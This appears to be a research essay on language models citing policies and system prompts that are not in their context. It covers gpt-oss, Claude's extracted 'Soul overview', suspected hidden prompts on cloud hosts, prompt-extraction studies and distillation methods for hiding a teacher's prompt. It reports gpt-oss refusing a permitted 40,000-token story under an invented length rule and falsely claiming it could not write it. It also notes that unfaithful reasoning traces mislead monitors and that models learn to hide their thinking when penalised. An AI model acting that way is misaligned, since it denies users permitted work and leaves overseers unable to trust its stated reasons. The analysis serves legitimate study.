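The model card warns that the traces can contain hallucinated content, including "language that does not reflect OpenAI's standard safety policies". This wording is broad enough to cover both reasoning that breaks the policies and reasoning that misstates them.

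OpenAI's factual tests give some idea of how these models behave when they can't recall something. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b without web access answered 17% correctly and 78% incorrectly, and left about 5% unanswered. The smaller model was right 7% of the time and wrong 91% of the time. The models should recall a safety policy better than this, because safety training repeats the same rules, whereas an obscure fact may occur only once or twice in the training data. But a model that so rarely leaves a question unanswered is also likely to complete "The policy says" even when it doesn't remember the policy.

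Some of its completions can be compared with the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should behave. The comparison is limited because this version of the Spec dates from 27 October 2025, twelve weeks after gpt-oss came out. OpenAI also notes that the public text may lack some details and that its models do not yet fully follow it.

#### A rule about long answers

In *gpt-oss120b does not actually support 131072 output tokens*, Theodophilus posted a trace from the larger model. The user had asked for a 40,000-token fantasy story and told the model it could write up to 131,072 tokens. In its reasoning, the model cited a policy on "Excessively Long Output", under which the assistant should decline requests for more than "5k characters (or similar)" and offer shorter segments. It then wrote, "This is not exactly but something like that," and restated the rule with a different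 threshold of about 100 pages.

The Spec has almost the opposite rule. A model should generally do what the user asks without objecting, however long the answer has to be. One of the Spec's examples of a violation is refusing because the required output is too long.

The trace partly resembles another of the Spec's examples, in which a developer has capped responses at 1,024 tokens and a user wants changes to a file longer than that. The correct response there is to explain the limit and do the job in parts. The model proposed a similar remedy where length was not a constraint, since the story would have taken up less than a third of the permitted length.

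The model's reasoning also gave the rule too much authority. OpenAI ranks its instructions, and the section of the Spec on length has the lowest rank, "guideline", which a user can override even implicitly. Theodophilus had overridden it explicitly. So even if the model had remembered a real guideline about length, it should have written the story.

Theodophilus suspects that OpenAI left in restrictions written for older GPT models. The trace does include a response limit for ChatGPT of "about 4096 or 8192 tokens". If he is right, the model accurately recalled an outdated policy. The uncertain wording counts against that, but it is hard to rule out with only the later Spec for comparison. Any policy learned in training can go out of date. Guan and colleagues expect OpenAI's policies to keep changing, and the company cannot update copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

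#### A rule about a thought experiment

In a trace that busssard posted, gpt-oss considers whether it may write a limerick about Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. The policy it cites is only partly consistent. The model first puts the Basilisk under "dangerous content", then lists it among discussions of hypothetical harmful AI, and then gives it a section of its own, which forbids advice that "leads to increased fear or encourages the basilisk". It presents each version as if quoting, and at one point writes "Let's read the relevant snippet", though it has no document to read.

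One clause in the same trace forbids advice that could "facilitate the planning or execution" of violent or non-violent wrongdoing. When a user asked gpt-oss-20b how to delete its own model files, its trace contained the same clause almost word for word. The o1 trace that OpenAI published also describes the user as seeking "instructions or advice that facilitate wrongdoing". This similarity across separate conversations suggests that the models learned the clause from a common source, most likely a policy in their training. The Basilisk rule could then be an invented addition to a recalled list, as one would expect from a student model that learned the form of its policies better than their contents.

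Busssard also asked the model for its entire policy. It decided to refuse, citing a rule that "Requests for policy or internal documentation should be refused." OpenAI publishes the Spec so that people can know the rules, and has placed it in the public domain. But the Spec also refers to more detailed policies and has a section on not revealing privileged information. The model may have recalled a real restriction, applied one too broadly, or made one up, and we can't tell which from the published text.

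The Spec also tells the assistant to count "all instructions in the Model Spec" among the instructions that may apply to a conversation, in addition to those in the messages. OpenAI therefore intends its models to treat a document outside the context as binding, so a model that writes "I must follow OpenAI's policy" is describing its situation correctly. It is wrong when it writes as though the text were in the context, or quotes a clause that the document lacks.

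### The same models with the policy in context

OpenAI also offers versions of the two gpt-oss models that are given a policy to read. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes these fine-tuned models, which classify messages or whole conversations according to a policy that the developer supplies each time the model runs. The model reasons about the policy before giving its verdict.

If gpt-oss-safeguard writes that the policy forbids something, the developer can search the policy for the rule. A misquotation is then an ordinary faithfulness error, which a program could often catch. The developer can also change a rule without retraining the model. However, the model must process the policy again for every classification, which context distillation was designed to avoid.

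Having the policy in context does not guarantee that the model uses only that policy. Because gpt-oss-safeguard comes from gpt-oss, it may retain some memory of OpenAI's own rules, and a developer whose policy is more permissive could find those rules in the model's reasoning. Researchers could test this by giving gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard the same requests, with and without a policy in context, and counting how many of the clauses they cite appear in the supplied text.

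### The document inside Claude

The best evidence of accurate recall comes from the "Soul overview" that Richard Weiss extracted from Claude 4.5 Opus in late 2025. Weiss was initially sceptical because, as he explains in a passage that Willison quotes, Claude models since Claude 4 had often made up sections at the beginning of their system message. But this section seemed unusually specific, so he regenerated the response ten times. The only difference he saw was one missing parenthetical. The Basilisk rule, by contrast, changed several times within a single trace.

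Consistency is useful evidence but not proof, because a model that always chooses the most probable next token will repeat an invented text as exactly as a real one. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Askell confirmed that the document was real and that Anthropic had used it "in SL", meaning supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts. She added that the extracted versions were not always completely accurate but that most were "pretty faithful to the underlying document".

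That is a developer's overall judgement, not a count of errors, but it comes from someone who could compare the extractions with the original. Outsiders can now make a similar comparison with the version Anthropic published in January 2026, which Willison puts at over 35,000 tokens. But Askell said in December that Anthropic was still working on the document, so a difference between an extraction and the published text might be an edit by Anthropic rather than a mistake by the model.

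Claude's recall may have been so much more stable than gpt-oss's because Anthropic trained Claude on the document itself, whereas a student in deliberative alignment trains on another model's remarks about a document. This explanation is only plausible, since Askell did not describe the training in detail and gpt-oss is also a much weaker model.

### Whether the citations should stay

The main argument for keeping citations is that they show a human or model monitor which rule the model's reasoning relies on. A developer who sees only a refusal has little evidence of what caused it. If the trace cites a rule against helping with wrongdoing, the developer can see that the model misjudged the request or that the rule is too broad. Guan and colleagues argue that reasoning over explicit policies makes alignment more interpretable, and hope to train models that are "right for the right reasons".

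Penalising the citations to remove them could also do damage. The gpt-oss model card cites OpenAI's earlier finding that models can learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving if training directly punishes bad thoughts in their traces. A model penalised for writing "the policy says" might keep applying a half-remembered rule without mentioning it, which would make the invented rule about long answers much harder to find. This objection applies to penalties on the trace during reinforcement learning, and less to editing the teacher's text before fine-tuning.

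A citation from memory may be wrong, and the context contains nothing to check it against. How much this matters depends on who is monitoring. OpenAI can compare what its models cite with its own specifications. A company that runs gpt-oss on its own servers has at best the public Model Spec, although OpenAI encourages such companies in the model card to build their own monitoring systems.

A wrong citation can still help a monitor predict what the model will do. Theodophilus's model stated a rule against long outputs and then refused to write one, so the stated rule matched its behavior even though OpenAI's published rule is different. But wrong citations could mislead a monitor that has to confirm the model follows the company's policy, because a trace full of confident quotations can look like compliance even when the policy contains no such clauses.

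The policy a model cites may also not be the reason it acted as it did. BlueDot Impact connects deliberative alignment to the wider question of whether a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects the process that produced its answer. In the exchange about deleting model files, the system prompt told gpt-oss-20b that it cared only about self-preservation. The model refused to help, cited the policy on wrongdoing as the reason, and never mentioned the system prompt. Without that instruction, it treated the same request as allowed and gave the user a checklist. The instruction evidently changed the outcome, but a monitor who read only the trace would have attributed the refusal to the policy. Results were similar when the instruction came from the user instead. These were one person's informal tests, so they show that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often it does.

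Some evidence also suggests that citing detailed rules makes answers worse. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* compares models that refer to extensive safety codes with models that learn from simple codes and illustrative cases. Referring to explicit codes reduced harmful answers only inconsistently and made the models systematically less helpful. The authors say cases work better because they avoid rigid adherence to narrowly listed rules. The finding concerns the style of reasoning, so it would count against detailed citations even if models recalled the rules perfectly.

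A common compromise is to keep the citations in the reasoning trace and out of the answer. OpenAI does something close to this. Its Model Spec describes hidden reasoning that users and developers see only in summary, if at all, and discourages the assistant from commenting on itself in its responses. For gpt-oss, whose traces are open, the model card tells developers to filter, moderate or summarise them before showing them to users.

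Hiding the reasoning from users depends on software separating it from the answer. The gpt-oss models write both as one stream of text, with markers showing which is which. Ronacher points out that the reasoning between the markers is just text, which user interfaces have to detect. An application that mishandles the markers will show users every "according to policy" in the reasoning.

The model card also instructs developers to remove the reasoning of earlier turns from a continuing conversation. A useful side effect is that this keeps any clause invented in that reasoning out of the context of later turns, where the model could cite it as text it had really been given.

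A policy cited only in a model's reasoning trace can still influence its answer. Theodophilus's model cited an invented "Excessively Long Output" policy in its trace but did not mention it in the reply. The reply contained an apology and the false claim that the model could not fit so long a story into a single response, although the user had said otherwise and the model card lists a context length of 131,072 tokens.

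## How the references mislead users and operators

Someone who reads "the policy says" in a model's output will assume that somebody wrote the policy. If the model runs on a cloud service, they will suspect the company that hosts it, because a host can add text to the context that customers never see. Two developers who used gpt-oss through cloud services suspected their hosts of doing this. The first was probably wrong, and the second may have been partly right.

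### Two suspected system prompts

When gpt-oss appeared on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running its own and other companies' AI models, andersonbcdefg went to the web page for trying out models and typed a favourite test question: "Who are you and what do you want with my family?" The model answered as DAN, a persona that internet users had devised to make ChatGPT ignore its rules. In a new chat, it answered as ordinary ChatGPT. In later chats, it answered as a humble farmer who loved to talk about farming, as what seemed to be a conspiracy theorist, and as a model that had to begin each word with a different letter.

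The developer, andersonbcdefg, had not changed any settings, and the system prompt box was empty each time. The developer first concluded that Amazon was inserting random system prompts and hiding them, possibly also for customers who called the model from their own software. After talking to machine-learning acquaintances on Twitter, the developer wrote in an addendum that Amazon had most likely supplied no system prompt and the model had made some up.

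The post includes nothing from Amazon, so the second explanation is also a guess. The changing personas don't show which explanation is right, since randomly inserted prompts would also have produced a different character each time. Invention is more likely, mainly because Amazon had no reason to spoil its own product. It would also fit the averaging result, since a model that has learned from conversations under many personas may pick one when given none. Whether OpenAI's training had that effect on gpt-oss is unknown.

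In *Hosted gpt-oss endpoint system prompts contain "You have no access to tools"*, satusky reported better evidence of hidden text. Satusky was running gpt-oss on Databricks, a data and AI platform, for a research project in which models had to call tools (outside functions such as a search). The smaller gpt-oss model failed about one call in 12, and the larger one nearly one in four. Their system prompts were also ten times as long as those of the three other models in the comparison. Satusky then got gpt-oss-20b to print its system prompt, and the output included "You have no access to tools".

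The length doesn't depend on anything the model wrote, so it is good evidence that the context held text the user had not supplied. But it doesn't show what that text was. Software that runs gpt-oss can add its own text. For example, vLLM inserts tools into the system prompt so that the model can use them, according to its *GPT OSS* guide. The only source for the sentence denying access to tools was the smaller model's output on a first try, and the larger model failed about three times as often.

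A Databricks employee replied that he could not comment on the prompt template, but that the company's documentation lists both models as able to call tools. He suggested a setting that requires a tool call. The forum marks this reply as the accepted solution, but satusky answered that the failures continued with the setting on. Across about 48,000 calls to five models, the failures occurred only with gpt-oss. The thread ends with a plan to file a support ticket, and nobody in it confirms whether the sentence was in the prompt. If it was, removing it might reduce the failures. If the model invented it, Databricks could search its template for a fault that isn't there while the real cause remains.

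### Permitted work and missing rules

Theodophilus ran gpt-oss on his own server, so he could not blame a hosting provider when it refused his request for a 40,000-token story. He had stated the permitted length in two places, and OpenAI's *gpt oss* page gives the same maximum. The model made similar arguments over several attempts, whichever program he used to send the request. It occasionally agreed when he changed the prompts, and then typically wrote about 15,000 tokens of what he considered pretty decent prose. The model could therefore do at least a good part of the work it was refusing.

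He was both the operator and the user, and his case illustrates a problem for operators in general. His prompt already gave the right limit, but when a model cites a rule, operators naturally look for it in the prompt, which is also the easiest thing to fix. If the model learned the rule in training, they can't remove it by deleting a line from the prompt, though rewording the prompt may make the model less likely to bring it up.

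Theodophilus blamed OpenAI for leaving old restrictions in the model, and a later post in the thread refers to a "hidden policy layer". Blaming OpenAI had some basis, because it trained gpt-oss to cite its policies from memory and, according to its *gpt oss model card*, designed the models to follow its safety policies by default. But the length of a fantasy story has little to do with safety.

He also warned that such policies would encourage people to use "abliterated" versions, which are copies modified to stop the model refusing. These copies lose the refusals OpenAI intended along with the mistaken ones, so a false rule about length can lead people to discard the real rules about dangerous requests. Switching may not solve the problem either, since according to one post in the thread, an abliterated version behaved better but still struggled to accept that it had so much room to write.

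Users can also publish an invented rule as fact. busssard headlined a post with the claim that OpenAI's policy contains directions on Roko's Basilisk, an obscure thought experiment, and asked readers what else they had found out about the policy. The evidence was a single, inconsistent reasoning trace. Nobody replied, but a reader who saw only the headline would have been misinformed about OpenAI's policy.

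In December 2023, Grok refused to modify malware and cited OpenAI's use case policy. The refusal would have misled users more if it had cited "our use case policy" instead. xAI may well have wanted its model to refuse, so users would have taken the rule for xAI's own, and anyone who objected would have complained to xAI.

Two years later, models still often named the wrong company as their developer. In *Just Ask* (2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues questioned 41 commercial models about their instructions, and 11 claimed a developer other than their own. Five named OpenAI, the most common false answer. Step3, made by the Chinese company StepFun, named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on how the researchers asked. Zheng and colleagues blame the false answers on other models' outputs in the training data, as xAI's Igor Babuschkin did for Grok.

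### Asking a model for its system prompt

Researchers, too, sometimes learn about a system prompt by asking the model to repeat it. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) measured how well this works. They gave 11 models secret prompts, asked for each prompt in many ways, and trained another model to estimate whether an answer was correct by comparing it with the others. They reasoned that answers that agree are less likely to be hallucinations. For most models, more than 90% of the answers the method rated reliable were correct.

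But every one of these tests had a prompt to find, so they couldn't show how often a model without a prompt gives answers that agree. Let π be the share of models that have a prompt, s the chance that such a model's answers agree, and f the chance that the answers agree when there is no prompt. The probability that a set of agreeing answers comes from a model with a prompt is

P(prompt | agreement) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

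Suppose half of the models have a prompt and s is 0.9. The probability is then 95% if f is 0.05, but only 60% if f is 0.6.

Some evidence suggests that f can be high. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, asked GPT-4o 20 times which version of Claude it was, using OpenAI's API with no system prompt. The model routinely answered that it was "based on Claude 2.0", and denied being Claude only once. In the ChatGPT web interface, where it appears to have a system prompt that begins by naming it, it corrected the question's premise every time. The question was leading, but the false answers were specific and consistent.

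Zheng and colleagues also relied on agreement between a model's answers. They counted an average similarity in meaning of 0.7 or more as a successful extraction and reported success with all 41 models. The success rate falls to 73% with a threshold of 0.8 and to 46% with 0.85. The larger gpt-oss model scored 0.79, which is below both of these higher thresholds. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, and did not report a control run with an empty prompt. A request sent this way often has no system prompt unless the caller writes one, so some of the models may have had nothing to reveal.

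The answers fit that possibility. Only 2% reproduced actual prompt text, while 68% consisted of a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, harmless and honest. An assistant trained to have those qualities could describe itself that way without any instructions in its context. The researchers nevertheless treat the answers as system prompts and conclude that the industry's system prompts have almost universally adopted these principles.

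Zheng and colleagues' comparisons with known texts are more convincing. Grok's answer had a similarity of 0.89 to the system prompt xAI had published, and an answer from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 0.94 against text recovered from the program. A controlled test on four models is weaker evidence. The researchers planted prompts in the models' contexts, but they built these prompts from guidelines extracted in the first experiment, so a model could score fairly well by describing itself as it had before, without using the planted prompt. They acknowledge that their score measures agreement, not accuracy, when there is no public prompt for comparison.

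A single answer can also combine text from the context with text from memory. On 5 July 2025, Lehr and colleagues got Claude Sonnet 4 to give them the first few lines of its system prompt. One line had the correct date, which the model must have read in its context. The next gave August 2023 as the last update to Claude's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues show that Anthropic's March 2024 system prompt for an earlier model, Claude 3, has the same August 2023 date. Since that prompt had been public for over a year, Claude Sonnet 4 may have learned the line in training.

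Alternatively, Anthropic may have left an old line in the new prompt. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) found many dates, version numbers and web addresses in system prompts that could become outdated in this way. Lehr's team could have looked for the answer in Anthropic's published prompts, which go back to July 2024. A mistake about this would not have affected their main results, because they wrote the system prompts themselves in the key experiments.

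Patsakis and colleagues also offer a rough check on extracted prompts. They studied 407 system prompts from public collections, 376 of them leaked or reconstructed and impossible to verify. For five Claude models, they could compare a leaked version with the one Anthropic had published. On average, the leaked version contained 76% of the published text, measured in five-word sequences, with a range from 38% to 94%. Leaked prompts can therefore contain a good deal of real text. But these five leaked versions averaged about 20,200 words and the published ones only 3,100, so the comparison confirms roughly an eighth of the leaked text. Much of the rest describes tools, which is plausible for a system prompt but unconfirmed.

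### Finding where a cited text came from

An operator who sees an unfamiliar rule may first ask the model about it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust the answer. The researchers inserted a sentence into the reasoning of three open-weight models, telling them to leave an obvious item off a list. One such sentence ruled out Einstein as a great scientist because the model hated humans. The models usually left the item out. When asked why it was missing, they gave the inserted reason in only 1% to 18% of cases, depending on the model, and otherwise mostly gave unrelated explanations. With milder reasons, the range was 14% to 71%. A model's account of why it refused something may be just as unreliable.

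It is better to log the fully rendered prompt, which is everything the model receives after the software combines the system prompt, the developer's instructions, any tool descriptions and the conversation. In sample code from the *gpt oss* repository, one function converts all of these messages into tokens, so its output is a good thing to log. The sample also creates a system message from default settings, without any text from the developer. A second trace from busssard mentions a system message, "You are a helpful assistant", which could be a default of this kind, but the only evidence that the message existed is again what the model wrote.

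If the cited text is in the log, the operator needs to find out how it got there. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) traces all four documented fabrications by an AI agent in everyday use to misleading text that the surrounding software had put in the agent's context, such as error messages saved in a cache and old alerts left in the chat history. An operator who had attributed these fabrications to hallucination would have tried to fix the model instead of the software.

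Customers of a hosted service usually can't see the rendered prompt, but if the model's weights are public, they can run it themselves with an empty prompt and ask the same questions. If gpt-oss had also adopted a farmer persona on a private machine, a hidden prompt from Amazon would not have been needed to explain the persona in the playground. Likewise, if the model had claimed on the private machine that it had no access to tools, its statement on Databricks would have been much weaker evidence of a real instruction. Customers need to check the rendered prompt in this test too, since the template may add defaults.

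One run with an empty prompt is not enough to tell whether a model produces a phrase without being given it. If the phrase appears in 10% of the model's answers, it will be absent from a single run 90% of the time, but from all of 30 runs only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). Even if the phrase never appears with an empty prompt, the original prompt may not have contained it, because something else in that prompt could have led the model to recall or invent it.

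The repeated runs should use ordinary random sampling, so that an invented text can vary. If the rule changes from one answer to the next, the model is probably inventing it or remembering it badly. Stable wording rules out most inventions, because an exact copy is likely only when the model gives each correct token a very high probability. For a 300-token text, the chance of an exact copy is about 74% (0.999³⁰⁰) if that probability is 0.999, but only 5% if it is 0.99. Repeated sampling shows how high these probabilities are, but it can't show whether the model is copying from its context or reciting from memory, because they can be equally high in either case.

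| Check | Text in the context | Recalled text | Invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in the rendered prompt? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it appear with an empty prompt? | Not unless also memorised | Often | Often |
| Is the wording stable across samples? | Usually | If well memorised | Seldom |
| Can it include facts newer than the training data, such as today's date? | Yes | No | Only by a lucky guess |

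Claude's "Soul overview" is an example of recalled text that passes the test of stable wording.

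## Stopping the teacher from mentioning its hidden prompt

A student learns to write "The policy says" because its teacher writes the phrase or, in on-policy training, gives it a high probability. A training team can try to remove the phrase from the teacher's outputs and probabilities before the student learns from them. The easiest way is to add a line to the hidden prompt telling the teacher not to mention the prompt.

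### Telling the teacher not to mention it

In *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) had a model expand experts' solutions to hard maths problems into longer reasoning. The teacher was a copy of the student that also received the expert's work, under the heading "Reference Solution(s)". They instructed it to reason as if solving the problem for the first time, and to "never explicitly acknowledge these instructions or cite the provided solution(s)".

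Telling the teacher not to mention the solution worked well enough with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answers without a long reasoning trace. Qwen3, which writes one, often referred to the solution or the prompt anyway. Mendes and colleagues attribute this to the reflective nature of reasoning models. Such a model works out its task in the trace, and the rule against mentioning the solution is part of that task. If the teacher writes "I shouldn't mention the reference solution", the student learns to refer to a solution and a rule that it wasn't given.

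Wu and colleagues told their teacher "do not discuss the hint itself", and their prompt for writing the hints banned any mention of a reference solution. The teacher's text still averaged about 25 matches per attempt for the twelve phrases they counted, including "the hint says" and "given answer", though a few very repetitive attempts could account for much of that average. There was no run without the instruction, so the instruction may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't solve the problem.

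In on-policy distillation, the instruction has to make the teacher less likely than the student to mention the prompt. Suppose that in the earlier worked example, an instruction cuts the teacher's use of "Per my guidelines" from 20% of answers to 1%, while the student starts at 0.1%. The reward for the phrase is then ln(0.01 / 0.001) ≈ 2.3, so training still teaches it. If the instruction cut the teacher's rate to 0.01%, the reward would be about −2.3 and training would discourage the phrase.

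### Rewording the hidden text

Mendes and colleagues label a text "Reference Solution(s)" in their prompt and then forbid the teacher to cite it. It may be easier not to present the text as a document. In *IdeaAnchor*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of doing this while training Qwen3-8B to propose research ideas from summaries of related papers.

They started from published papers. For each one, a language model identified the earlier work behind it and listed criteria that a similar idea should meet, such as recognising a certain gap in the literature. The teacher received this material as its hidden prompt and wrote the proposals that the student trained on.

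The researchers compared six ways of presenting the material against a baseline that simply put it in the prompt. They generated 50 outputs with each, five for each of ten problems. They searched the outputs for phrases such as "the rubric says" and read all of them. ROUGE-L, in the last column, measures word overlap with a reference text.

| What the teacher received | Outputs citing the hidden text | Criteria met | ROUGE-L |
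|---|---|---|---|
| The material as it stood (baseline) | 100% | 0.836 | 0.147 |
| The material as the model's own knowledge | 0% | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| Single keywords | 0% | 0.522 | 0.164 |
| A description of the qualities of a good output | 4% | 1.000 | 0.192 |
| The material for criticising and revising its own first draft | 4% (false positives) | 1.000 | 0.193 |
| The material through stages of exploring, reflecting and refining | 4% (false positives) | 0.955 | 0.186 |
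| Only the weight of each criterion | 2% | 0.701 | 0.156 |

The false positives are ordinary academic uses of the word "criterion". Keywords and weights kept citations low, but they also left out much of what the teacher needed to know. For training, Chen and colleagues presented the material as the model's own knowledge. They rewrote each criterion as something the model had already noticed, beginning "From your reading of the recent literature, you have observed", and avoided words like "criteria" and "guidance". The pharmacy could similarly replace its policy with "You believe that questions about doses are for a pharmacist", so that the teacher has no document to cite.

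The improvement over the baseline's 100% is less clear-cut than it looks, because the baseline also lacked the structural tags that organised the other outputs. None of the six alternatives was a plain instruction not to mention the material, so the experiment doesn't show how well one would have worked. Fifty outputs are also too few to distinguish 0% from 4%. If the true rate were 5.8%, 50 independent outputs would still contain no citations about one time in twenty, and these outputs are less informative than independent ones because they share ten problems.

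The teacher also relied on the hidden material at least as much after it stopped citing it, and overlap with the reference text rose from 0.147 to 0.193. The wording could also produce a version of the same error that a search for "rubric" would not catch. A student that learns to write "I have observed in the recent literature" may be claiming to have read papers it has not, although it does receive summaries of some.

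These figures describe the teacher's outputs. The self-distilled student met 16.3% of the criteria on a separate benchmark of 924 papers, up from 10.9% before training. That benchmark is stricter, so the teacher's perfect score isn't directly comparable, but a teacher with the criteria in its prompt should meet them. Much of the teacher's advantage evidently didn't carry over to the student, which works without that prompt.

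### The wording of safety prompts

The wording of a safety prompt affects whether a sentence the teacher repeats from it will still be true for the student. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave their teacher one hidden text for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. The student saw neither text and learned by on-policy distillation.

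To find a good text for harmful requests, they had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidates. The candidates could not mention "the user" or "the assistant", but they could mention a policy. One of the six suggested framings was "our content policy prohibits...". The others included a rule, a role and an appeal to real-world harm. Fu and colleagues then ranked the candidates by what they call the teacher flip rate:

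TFR(c) = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ answer to request i is unsafe without c and safe with c ]

where c is the candidate text, N is the number of harmful requests, and 1[...] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The score depends only on whether the answer is safe. A candidate that makes the teacher cite a policy in every trace can therefore rank as high as one that never does.

The chosen text flipped 54% to 78% of answers, depending on the model. It opens with "This prompt contains a harmful request" and continues "Your only allowed action is to refuse." If the teacher repeats the first sentence, the student learns a statement that is still true, because it describes a request the student can also see, but repeating the second teaches the student to cite a restriction that isn't in its context. The text also calls for only a brief refusal, which leaves little room to cite the restriction in the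 answer, though a reasoning model might still discuss it in its trace.

A hidden prompt that mostly explained what was wrong with the request would give the teacher more to say that is also true for the student. It would still have to be forceful enough to flip answers. A milder candidate, which told the model to "refuse silently", flipped only 9% to 19% of them. After training with it, Qwen3-0.6B still gave harmful responses to 73% of requests on one benchmark, compared with 5% after training with the chosen prompt. The 30 candidates already cover different framings, so it would be fairly easy to count how often the teacher mentions each one in its traces and compare that with its flip rate.

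### Letting the student write some of the words

After their instruction failed with Qwen3, Mendes and colleagues had the teacher and student write the training text together. At each position, the student proposes a token. If the teacher gives that token a probability of at least τ (set to 0.8), it stays. Otherwise, the teacher picks a token.

Their rule makes it possible to work out how often a citation gets through. At most one token can have a teacher probability of 0.8 or more. Call it u, and let p be the student's probabilities and q the teacher's. Any other token v then appears with probability

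P(v) = (1 − p(u)) · q(v)

Suppose the teacher gives 85% to an ordinary word and 10% to the first word of a citation, and the student proposes the ordinary word 90% of the time. The teacher then chooses the word only in the other 10% of cases, so the citation begins with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But if the teacher gives its most likely word only 70%, no proposal passes. The teacher always chooses the word, and the citation begins 10% of the time, as it would without the student. The rule also helps to complete a citation that has begun. After "the reference", the teacher gives "solution" a high probability, so the rule rejects almost any other proposal.

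Raising τ gives the teacher more control. At 0.99 and above, the text was more often correct, but it often cited the "reference solution" and read much like the teacher's own. Mendes and colleagues picked the best-performing value below that range. They also cut off the reasoning models' text at 256 tokens, before the teacher could keep returning to the solution. Joint writing improved the results for Qwen3-8B and slightly worsened them for Qwen2.5.

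Wu and colleagues later ran this method on their own hard problems and found 31.46 phrase matches per trace, compared with 26.35 for a teacher that simply had the solution in its prompt. They kept only traces that reached a correct final answer, which must usually have taken far more than 256 tokens. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the original one, but it suggests that stopping early was an important part of the method.

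### Limiting the teacher to words the student might use

Wu and colleagues' own method, Self-Steered Reasoner, reverses the roles. The student determines which tokens are allowed, and the teacher chooses among them. If p(v) is the probability that the student gives to token v without the hint, and q(v) is the teacher's probability with it, the next token comes from

r(v) = q(v) · 1[p(v) > δ] / Σ_u q(u) · 1[p(u) > δ]

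where δ is 0.02. The numerator removes every token that the student considers too unlikely, and the denominator rescales the rest to sum to one. Suppose the model is about to start a sentence:

| Next word | Student, no hint | Teacher, with hint | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| According (to the hint) | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Since | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| So | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Wait | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
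| All others, each below 0.02 | 0.049 | 0.05 | 0 |

The filter removes the teacher's most likely word, but the hint still raises the probability of "Since" from 5% to 67%. Of all distributions that use only the allowed tokens, r is the closest to the teacher's distribution q, as measured by D_KL(r ‖ q). This divergence is −ln of the probability that the filter keeps, here −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80 nats. If the filter removes all of the teacher's candidates, the student picks the next token and the teacher resumes at the one after.

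#### What the filter costs

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on 197 hard problems. For each problem, the teacher continued the same 16 failed attempts from the same points, with the same hints, both with and without the filter. The filter left only 0.02 phrase matches per attempt, but it cut the share of correct attempts from 68.6% to 5.7% and the share of problems solved at least once from 92.9% to 32.0%. A correct solution therefore took about twelve times as many attempts.

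Some of the lost accuracy may not matter for training, because a teacher with a detailed hint can reach the right answer by steps the student could never have found. Wu and colleagues looked for this dependence on the hint by measuring how much a trace raises the model's probability of reciting the reference solution. On the 60 problems that the teacher solved both with and without the filter, this score fell from 8.4% to 5.6%, so the filter reduced dependence on the hint as well as the obvious phrases. Overlap with the correct answer, another of their measures, fell from 76% to 42% across all attempts. It hardly changed on problems solved both ways (85.0% and 84.5%), which suggests that the overall fall mostly reflects fewer correct answers.

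But the filter also blocks useful steps. If a proof needs a technique that the student assigns a 1% probability, the teacher can't introduce it directly, however good the hint is.

A separate test shows how the balance depends on δ. In this test, the teacher had the reference solution with the final answer removed and attempted each problem once, from the beginning.

| Threshold δ | Problems solved, of 197 | Phrase matches per attempt |
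|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 0.041 |
| 0.02 | 31 | 0.159 |
| 0.01 | 46 | 0.328 |
| 0.001 | 119 | 2.015 |

At the same threshold of 0.02, there were about eight times as many matches here as in the main test. Here the teacher wrote the whole attempt and had a near-complete solution, whereas in the main test it had a hint that the model had edited to remove answers. The content of the hidden text therefore still seems to matter when a filter is in place.

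#### Repeated correction

Wu and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by repeatedly correcting failed attempts. In each round, the model summarises a failed attempt, compares the summary with the reference solution and writes a hint about what went wrong. They then find the places where the hint would most change the model's next token, and pick one of the top ten at random. They keep the attempt up to that point, and the teacher writes the rest under the filter. If the answer is still wrong, the new attempt goes into the next round and gets a new hint.

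With 16 attempts per problem, this solved 30.5% of the problems after one round, 52.8% after two, 59.4% after three and 74.6% (147 of 197) after four. Using the same 64 continuations to correct 64 different failures once each solved only 51.8%. A second correction can fix a mistake that the first one exposed, while keeping whatever was already right. When the teacher had to restart each solution from the beginning, one round solved only 7 problems, compared with 60 when it kept the earlier text.

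#### The final training data

The finished training set had four traces for each of the 147 problems, or 588 in total, some of them duplicates. The phrase list found no matches in them, but GPT-5.6 found nine mentions when it checked every use of "hint" and "reference", an average of 0.015 per trace. The four competing methods averaged between 22 and 39 matches per trace. Wu and colleagues used only the list for those methods, so the real gap may be larger.

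About 1.5% of the training traces refer to a hint, assuming no trace contains more than one of the nine mentions. A student that matched this data perfectly would refer to a hint about as often on similar problems. After fine-tuning on the traces and further reinforcement learning, the model averaged 66.8% on three maths competitions, compared with 61.9% after reinforcement learning alone.

#### Using the filter with a policy

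The same filter should work for some policies but not others. The pharmacy's student probably gives "pharmacist" more than a 2% probability after "please ask your", so the teacher could still write it. But if the policy named a particular helpline that was absent from the student's training data, the filter would block the name. It would also block many of the citations that OpenAI's deliberative alignment is meant to teach.

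The filter also depends on the student not already referring to instructions it wasn't given. A model like gpt-oss, which cites policy even when there is none in its context, may well assign "policy" a probability above 2%, and the filter would then let the teacher write it. Teams would need to apply the filter before the student picks up such phrases, or take p from an earlier version of the model.

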